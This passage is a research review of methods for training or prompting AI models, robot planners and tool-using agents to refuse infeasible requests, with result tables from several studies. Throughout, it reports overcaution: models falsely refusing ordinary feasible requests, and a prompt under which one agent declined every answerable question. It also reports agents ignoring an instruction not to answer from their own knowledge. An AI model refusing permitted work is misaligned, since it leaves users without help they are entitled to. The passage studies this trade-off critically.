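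### Which training examples become refusals

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned OpenLLaMA-3B and LLaMA-2-7B on 12,784 examples from Alpaca, a public collection of instructions and responses. Some of the instructions ask for things a text model cannot do, but their responses are written as if it could. Training on these examples teaches a model to make things up.

The selection-based method finds such examples and changes their responses. GPT-4 estimates the feasibility of each instruction *x* five times, using the prompt described above, and a program averages the five estimates:

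$$\bar p(x)=\frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5}p_j(x)$$

If the average is below 0.5, the program replaces the original response with one of ten refusals chosen at random, such as "I can't perform that action." About 7.5% of the data, or roughly 960 examples, fell below the threshold. The model then goes through ordinary fine-tuning on the altered data.

This rule depends on GPT-4's assessment of what language models in general can do. A model with three billion parameters will fail at many tasks that GPT-4 labels feasible, and the data doesn't teach it to decline those. If GPT-4 mislabels a feasible task as infeasible, the mistake becomes a training example of a false refusal. The paper doesn't report an error rate for these labels.

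The researchers compared the selection-based method with two others, keeping the proportion of refusals the same:

- The augmentation method adds newly generated infeasible tasks with refusals and leaves the original examples unchanged, including the made-up responses.
- The random method replaces the responses to randomly chosen instructions. If 7.5% of instructions are infeasible, about 890 of its 960 refusals would be attached to feasible ones.

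They also trained each model on the unaltered data as a control.

### What the models refused

The researchers counted refusals by searching for words of apology, denial or abstention, so a letter of apology could count as a refusal. To measure helpfulness, they had GPT-4o compare each answer with one from LLaMA-2-7B-chat, a version of LLaMA-2 tuned for conversation. The win rate is the share of comparisons that the fine-tuned model won, averaged over both orders in which the two answers were presented.

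The table includes a second set of 200 infeasible tasks from an existing benchmark, TrustLLM. The ordinary requests are 185 Alpaca examples that the researchers kept out of training.

| Model and training data | Refused, Infeasible Benchmark | Refused, TrustLLM tasks | Refused, ordinary requests | Win rate, ordinary requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA-3B, unaltered | 6.3% | 10.5% | 5.9% | 35.7% |
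| OpenLLaMA-3B, random | 8.6% | 16.5% | 7.6% | 33.6% |
| OpenLLaMA-3B, selection | 20.0% | 66.0% | 8.6% | 33.5% |
| OpenLLaMA-3B, augmentation | 19.1% | 25.5% | 6.9% | 37.0% |
| LLaMA-2-7B, unaltered | 18.7% | 13.0% | 7.0% | 55.1% |
| LLaMA-2-7B, random | 29.1% | 14.0% | 18.4% | 29.6% |
| LLaMA-2-7B, selection | 32.1% | 73.5% | 8.1% | 44.3% |
| LLaMA-2-7B, augmentation | 30.0% | 17.5% | 6.5% | 43.2% |

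On the TrustLLM tasks, fine-tuning LLaMA-2-7B with refusals for randomly chosen examples barely changed its behaviour, while using refusals for the same proportion of selected examples raised its refusal rate by about 60 percentage points.

The method did less well on the Infeasible Benchmark. With LLaMA-2-7B, selection beat the random method by only three points, and the model still attempted about two thirds of the infeasible tasks. An earlier version of the paper, *Defining Boundaries* (Zhang, Xu and Cai, 2024), reported the fine-tuned models' refusals only on the TrustLLM tasks, which made the method look more successful. The researchers don't explain why results on the two tests differ so much, but the infeasible instructions in Alpaca may happen to resemble the TrustLLM tasks more closely.

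The Infeasible Benchmark attributes the weaker results of augmentation to the made-up responses it leaves in the training data, which then contains refusals for some infeasible tasks and confident answers for others. If the two groups were equally large and the model couldn't tell them apart, it would learn to refuse about half of such tasks. The actual refusal rates were 17.5% to 30.0%, so the tasks added by augmentation may also have differed in style from those in the tests.

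### Refusal and helpfulness

With selection, LLaMA-2-7B refused only two more of the 185 ordinary requests than the control did, and OpenLLaMA-3B refused five more. These differences are too small to show much. In a larger test on more than 700 feasible requests from another collection, Alpagasus, selection raised refusals from 8.5% to 12.9% for LLaMA-2-7B and from 7.3% to 13.4% for OpenLLaMA-3B. The word search may miscount some answers, but it probably miscounts the control's answers too, so the increases are more informative than the totals.

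Suppose LLaMA-2-7B received 1,000 requests, of which 50 were infeasible. At the Alpagasus rates, selection would cause about 42 extra false refusals. It would also add about 30 correct refusals if the infeasible requests resembled the TrustLLM tasks, but only about seven if they resembled those in the Infeasible Benchmark.

Zhang and colleagues describe the results as a trade-off between refusal and helpfulness. LLaMA-2-7B's win rate fell by about 11 points with selection and 12 with augmentation. OpenLLaMA-3B lost about two points with selection and gained one with augmentation. Each win rate is based on 185 requests and has a margin of error of about seven points, but LLaMA-2-7B also lost about eight points with either method on the larger Alpagasus test.

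False refusals explain only part of this loss. With augmentation, LLaMA-2-7B refused slightly fewer ordinary requests than the control in both tests, yet its win rate still fell, so the training must have made some of its other answers worse. The refusals, each a single short sentence, may have led the model to give shorter answers, but the paper doesn't report answer lengths.

The researchers also looked at individual false refusals and found three common types. The models declined some general knowledge questions, such as why people give Reddit Gold to administrators. They declined some requests for reflection or judgement, such as an example of an animal's heroism. They also declined questions that merely mentioned a tool, such as whether a synthesiser can reproduce a song. That question resembles an infeasible audio task, but a text model can easily answer it.

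### Adding feasible look-alikes

One remedy is to include such look-alikes in the training data with proper answers. Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) tested this with Llama-3 8B in *Refusal Tokens*. They used about 10,000 refusals of requests that were unsafe, incomplete, unanswerable or unsupported, or that treated the model as a person. They added about 1,000 harmless requests that resembled the refused ones. The figures below for correct refusals are simple averages over the five categories, and those for false refusals come from 379 look-alikes in the test set.

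| Added to ordinary training data | Correct refusals | False refusals of look-alikes |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 48.3% | 1.3% |
| Refusals | 88.4% | 31.8% |
| Refusals and look-alikes | 87.6% | 18.2% |
| Refusals, look-alikes and a refusal marker | 90.8% | 13.3% |

Refusal training raised false refusals by about 30 points, and adding one feasible look-alike for every ten refusals removed almost half of that increase. Correct refusals hardly changed. This supports adding feasible alternatives to iMotion-LLM's training data, although a driving planner would also have to interpret the road correctly.

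The marker works much like RationalVLA's reject marker, but the model writes it only if the marker's probability exceeds an adjustable threshold *T*. An operator can therefore make refusals more or less frequent without retraining. Jain and colleagues also trained a version with a separate marker for each category and lowered the threshold for two categories. Correct refusals in those categories rose from 85.2% to 90.1% and from 85.6% to 93.6%, while false refusals of look-alikes rose only from 11.6% to 11.9%. An adjustable threshold would also let researchers compare planners' false refusals at the same rate of missed refusals.

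Look-alikes may also matter more than a large number of ordinary examples. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) studied refusals of harmful requests. They made look-alikes by removing the harmful part of each training request. For example, a request for help breaking into a filing cabinet became one about opening it legally. They then trained a version of Llama-3 8B on harmful requests paired with refusals, together with either 248 of these look-alikes or about 22,000 general examples from Alpaca.

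The model refused 95.75% of school maths problems with the general examples and 0.99% with the look-alikes. It also became somewhat less safe, as the share of harmful requests it did not refuse rose from at most 1.4% to between 2.1% and 8.0%, depending on the test. It still refused 59.2% of one set of harmless requests designed to seem harmful, so 248 examples did not stop it from refusing harmless requests.

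### Choosing fewer or more refusals

Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4 to choose which instructions should have refusals. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, instead estimated how much each training example affected the model's own tendency to abstain. They replaced the responses in the most influential 2.5% of examples with abstentions and compared this with doing the same to an equal number of randomly chosen examples.

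OLMo2-1B, a model with about one billion parameters, declined 43.0% of unanswerable questions, up from 35.4%, compared with 38.5% for random replacement. The precision of its abstentions fell from 66.3% to 63.1%, but did not change with random replacement. In a similar experiment on harmful requests with the larger OLMo2-7B, the score on XSTest, a test of excessive refusal where higher is better, fell from 0.516 to 0.252, compared with 0.504 for random examples. Choosing a small number of refusals carefully can therefore make them more effective, but it can also increase false refusals.

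The best share of refusals varies. *FinRAG-12B* (2026) tried shares of unanswerable questions from 10% to 30% for a banking assistant that answers from retrieved documents, and found 22% best. Above 26%, the model declined too many questions it could have answered.

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, varied the share of unanswerable training problems more widely. They trained models on maths problems by reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs instead of supplying a response to copy. Some problems lacked information needed to solve them, and the correct response to these was "I don't know." When 10% of the training problems were unanswerable, Qwen2.5-7B declined about 80% of unanswerable test questions, compared with under 20% when none were. When half were unanswerable, it declined about 95%, but its accuracy on solvable problems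 fell from 55% with none to about 45%. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from about 36% to 25%.

The reward helps to explain the loss. A correct answer to a solvable problem earns 1, as does declining an unsolvable one, and everything else earns 0. Let *u* be the probability that a problem is unsolvable, given what the model can detect, and let *a* be the model's chance of answering correctly if it is solvable. Declining earns *u* on average and answering earns $(1-u)a$, so declining pays better when

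$$a<\frac{u}{1-u}$$

If a model couldn't distinguish solvable from unsolvable problems, *u* would equal the share of unsolvable problems in training. At a share of 10%, it would do best to decline any problem it had less than an 11% chance of solving. This threshold would rise to 43% at a share of 30%, and at 50% the model would gain by declining every problem it wasn't certain to solve. Real models can partly distinguish the two, so the effect is weaker, but the reward still encourages them to decline hard problems they might have solved.

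Accuracy does not always fall. *Abstain-R1* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning with unanswerable questions improved a small model's accuracy on answerable ones but modestly increased false refusals.

The high refusal rates may also depend on the prompt. Shi and colleagues added an instruction to every question telling the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a separate experiment in which half of the training prompts contained such an instruction. When the researchers removed the instruction from the test prompts, the model's accuracy on unanswerable questions fell to zero.

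## Prompting instead of training: RoboAbstention and tool-using agents

A general model that already understands images and text may not need training on infeasible commands, since telling it to check each command first might be enough. Yeke, Temirel and colleagues tested this for robot planning in *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026), using a benchmark called RoboAbstention. With a longer prompt, Google's planning model Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 Preview declined 93.6% of the commands it should not carry out, up from 18.2%. However, the benchmark contains no feasible commands, and in experiments that include them, prompts often increase false refusals too.

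### Commands built by fixed rules

RoboAbstention uses 1,250 images from five robotics data sets. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 lists the objects in each image with their colour, size, state and location, and names some objects that are absent. A program then applies fixed rules to the list. For instance, two bowls of the same colour allow an ambiguous command, and an object too big for a container allows an impossible one. Finally, the program fills in one of 171 sentence templates.

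This produced 6,069 commands in eight categories. The last column below shows the average results for six models that received no advice about abstaining (declining or asking a question).

| Category | Example | Commands | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing object | "Give me the rubber duck" (there is none) | 1,250 | 41.3% |
| Personal preference | "Hand me my favorite drink" | 242 | 25.0% |
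| Contradiction | "Give me the red wooden block without touching it" | 837 | 23.7% |
| Missing capability | "Does the orange smell bad?" | 1,067 | 17.9% |
| Unclear request | "Move that over there" | 1,246 | 12.0% |
| Already done | "Turn off the monitor" (it is off) | 957 | 11.6% |
| Physically impossible | "Put the keyboard inside the cup" | 50 | 9.3% |
| Ambiguous object | "Move the wooden block" (there are several) | 420 | 2.6% |

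Some labels are debatable. For example, if a user asks for the red bowl and there are two, either may be acceptable. Yeke and colleagues also acknowledge that mistakes in scene descriptions can cause wrong labels, but they give no error rate.

### Most planners go ahead

Gemini 2.5 Flash abstained most often, on 39.0% of the commands. Claude Sonnet 4.6 abstained on 26.4%, Llama 4 Maverick on 18.8%, Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 Preview on 16.5%, GPT-5.4 on 12.9% and Qwen 3.5 27B on 9.2%. The default prompt probably contributed to these low rates, because it instructed the models to be "action-oriented" and describe how they would complete the task, and did not mention refusing.

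Yeke and colleagues used another model to sort GPT-5.4's mistakes. In 964 cases it picked one of several possible targets without asking, and in 430 it invented a target, such as a red card that was not in the scene. More reasoning did not help the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini, which abstained on 14.2% of commands with no reasoning and 9.8% at the highest setting.

### What the longer prompts achieved

The researchers then tried three longer prompts on 1,000 of the commands. The first, the defensive prompt, describes abstaining as "a valid and expected robot behavior" and lists situations that call for it. The second gives nine worked examples, and the third combines the list with the examples.

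| Prompt | Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 Preview | GPT-5.4 Mini |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 18.2% | 15.4% |
| Defensive | 90.8% | 88.3% |
| Worked examples | 90.5% | 76.0% |
| Both | 93.6% | 88.6% |

The situations listed in the defensive prompt match the benchmark's eight categories, and eight of the worked examples cover one category each. The results therefore show that the models can use a list of problems to decide when to abstain, but not how they would handle a problem missing from the list. The results don't isolate the effect of the examples either, because the prompt with worked examples also tells the model that it may abstain.

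Prompting helped less in some categories. With the combined prompt, GPT-5.4 Mini abstained on 88.6% of all commands, but its average across the eight categories was only about 83%, so it must have done worse in some of the smaller ones. It abstained on every command about personal preferences, so it was probably weakest on ambiguous objects and physically impossible tasks.

A planner that abstained on every command would score 100% on this benchmark. The prompts tell the model to carry out clear and feasible commands, and one worked example shows it picking up a blue sponge. But Yeke and colleagues do not report how often the models abstained on feasible commands.

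Whether the prompt is useful depends on that missing figure. Suppose a robot receives 1,000 commands, 50 of which call for abstention. With the combined prompt, Gemini Robotics ER would correctly abstain on about 38 more of those 50. If the prompt also raised the false refusal rate by more than four percentage points, it would add more wrong refusals than correct ones. This rate should be easy to measure, because the same templates could produce feasible commands from the objects that are present.

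### When the test includes questions that have answers

Wu and colleagues tried similar prompts on their set of questions about indoor scenes, half of which can be answered. Their short prompt contains only a warning that a question may require abstention, while the detailed one lists five reasons to abstain, like the defensive prompt in RoboAbstention. They tested the prompts on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a vision-language model that was given recorded views, and on HM-EQA, an agent that explores before answering. The false refusal rates below are calculated from the published recall and precision.

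| System | Prompt | Declined unanswerable questions | Declined answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | default | 28.6% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | short | 75.9% | 58% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | detailed | 61.9% | 41% |
| HM-EQA | default | 27.2% | 21% |
| HM-EQA | short | 81.5% | 65% |
| HM-EQA | detailed | 99.5% | 100% |

With the detailed prompt, HM-EQA declined to answer almost every question, so on a test with only unanswerable questions it would have scored higher than every result in RoboAbstention. These systems are weaker than the ones Yeke and colleagues prompted, so the newer models may well be more selective.

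A larger model did better in a study of image editing but still made many false refusals. In *Visual Abstention in Unified Multimodal Models*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected 1,050 pairs of requests, each with one feasible and one infeasible request. An infeasible request might be to dry out the third pond from the left in a picture with only one pond. They compared reminding models that they could refuse with fine-tuning them.

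| System | Reminder | Refused infeasible requests | Refused feasible requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAGEL, a general image model | yes | 55.0% | 28.9% |
| UniREdit-BAGEL, a version specialised in editing | yes | 5.2% | 0.1% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, checking requests for a separate editor | yes | 83.6% | 27.8% |
| UniREdit-BAGEL, further trained on feasible requests only | no | 0.3% | not published |
| UniREdit-BAGEL, further trained on both kinds | no | 93.0% | 0.8% |

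The control model was trained only on feasible requests, from the same starting point and for the same number of steps as the model trained on both feasible and infeasible ones. Even with the reminder, the control refused only 8.4% of infeasible requests, so the infeasible examples clearly taught the other model to refuse. That model also completed 74.3% of feasible edits, against 72.0% for the control, so the infeasible examples did not make it worse at editing.

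If 5% of requests were infeasible, about 86% of the trained model's refusals would be correct, compared with 14% for Qwen3.5-122B. Infeasible requests may be more common than that. When Wu and colleagues asked 50 people to write questions about videos of indoor scenes, 32.4% of the 500 questions lacked a clear answer. At that rate, about 59% of Qwen3.5-122B's refusals would be correct.

The comparison somewhat favours training, because the training examples cover the same seven kinds of task as the test. In six of them, the same two language models wrote the infeasible requests for both training and testing, while the feasible ones came from an existing data set, so the trained model could have learned to recognise infeasible requests by their writing style. However, it gave the correct reason in 91.8% of its responses to infeasible requests, and style alone would not reveal that reason.

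### Taking away a tool that the task needs

Software agents that work by calling tools are easier to test, because a program can make a task infeasible by removing a tool. Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, had three models attempt tasks from four existing benchmarks and recorded which tools they used when they succeeded. If $S_j$ is the set of tools used by model *j*, and *T* is the full set available, the critical tools *C* and the reduced set $T'$ are

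$$C=\bigcap_j S_j,\qquad T'=T\setminus C$$

An agent asked to make a payment, for example, would no longer have the payment tool. The method produced 1,036 infeasible tasks. Two people checked 283 of them and confirmed that 268 (94.7%) were infeasible. In eight of the other 15, a remaining tool could do the missing tool's job, such as a wiki search replacing a dictionary.

The prompt tells each agent to check whether the task is feasible before starting and, if a required tool is missing, to reply "STOP" and name what is missing. It also forbids workarounds and answers from the model's own knowledge. The table gives each model's missed refusal rate and the share of ordinary tasks it failed, both averaged over the four benchmarks.

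| Model | Missed refusals | Ordinary tasks failed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 23.5% | 48.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.3% | 49.9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 44.7% | 41.0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 48.9% | 40.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.6% | 40.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 55.4% | 43.5% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 57.8% | 42.0% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 61.1% | 41.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 73.9% | 42.1% |

Cheng and colleagues do not report how often the models stopped on feasible tasks. If the models received the same prompt for the ordinary tasks, their false refusal rates cannot exceed the failure rates in the last column, but those limits are too loose to be very useful. GPT-5.5 and GPT-OSS-120B missed the fewest infeasible tasks and also failed the most ordinary ones. The researchers take GPT-5.5's result as a sign that it is better at telling infeasible tasks from feasible ones, but it may just stop more readily.

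Some missed refusals may also have done no harm. The paper lists 223 infeasible tasks that GPT-5.5 completed correctly, exactly the number on which it failed to stop. It is hard to believe that all of those attempts succeeded. But when the researchers examined 100 missed refusals across the models, they found that in 91 the agent had answered directly without calling a required tool. These agents ignored the instruction not to answer from their own knowledge, but some of their answers may have been right.

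Splitting the work between two models sharply reduced missed refusals. The rate fell to 2.6% when Qwen3.5-122B planned and GPT-OSS-120B carried out the plan. However, Cheng and colleagues tested these pairs only on infeasible tasks. To calculate an overall score for each pair, they used the second model's success rate when working alone. This assumes that the planner never stops a feasible task, so a planner that stopped every task would have scored even better.

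*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by scoring tasks in pairs. The two tasks in each of its 263 pairs differ by one change to the request, the tools or the environment. An agent must carry out one and decline the other, so an agent that always refuses scores zero. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled both tasks correctly in 59.5% of pairs. On average, the models passed 80.6% of the tasks they should have carried out, so their false refusal rate was at most 19.4%. They passed 59.1% of the tasks they should have declined. In 17.8% of all runs on those tasks, the agent failed because it didn't tell the user that it was declining, although it took no harmful action.

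When the problem was a missing tool, Gemini 3.1 Pro got both tasks right in 96.7% of pairs. That suggests a strong general model needs no fine-tuning to notice when it lacks a tool, although the category has fewer than 40 pairs. The model did so in only 33.3% of pairs when the request was ambiguous, and ambiguous objects were also the hardest category in RoboAbstention.

### Cost, ease of change and the need for language

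Writing a prompt takes little work, whereas Shi and colleagues needed 76,448 training examples and changed most of their model's parameters. The planner has to process the extra text with every command, but stopping early saves processing. In the tool experiments, an agent that failed to stop used 2.3 to 5.0 times as much text as one that stopped.

A prompt is also easier to change than a trained model. In one of RoboAbstention's worked examples, the robot declines to pick up "the warm cup" because a camera cannot measure temperature. If the robot later gets a heat sensor, an engineer can delete that example and add the sensor to the list of capabilities. A planner trained to refuse such commands would need new training examples to unlearn the refusal.

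The effect of prompting an agent to quit depends on the prompt's wording and on the model. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on 144 risky or unclear tasks with simulated tools. Telling the agents that they could quit raised the average safety score by 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 3. A prompt that listed when they must quit raised it by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. With this second prompt, Claude 4 Sonnet quit 72.2% of the tasks, but Llama 3.1 8B quit none. The study included no set of clear, harmless tasks, so it gives no false refusal rate.

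Prompting is least promising for robot policies that produce movements directly. Jang and colleagues added a sentence to the commands for six such policies, and it never made an arm hold still. Specialised training may also weaken a model's response to prompts, since the reminder that led BAGEL to refuse 55.0% of infeasible requests had little effect on UniREdit-BAGEL. But BAGEL also wrongly refused far more feasible requests, so it was not simply better at following the reminder.

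A robot can instead use a separate general model to check commands before they reach the policy, as Song and colleagues did with GPT-4o. Engineers can change the checker's prompt without retraining the policy, but each command takes longer, and the robot won't carry out feasible commands that the checker wrongly rejects. A planner that both judges the command and controls the arm avoids the extra step, but Sun and colleagues found that models refuse far less often when they control a gripper than when they answer in text. RoboAbstention can't measure this difference because its planners only describe what they would do.
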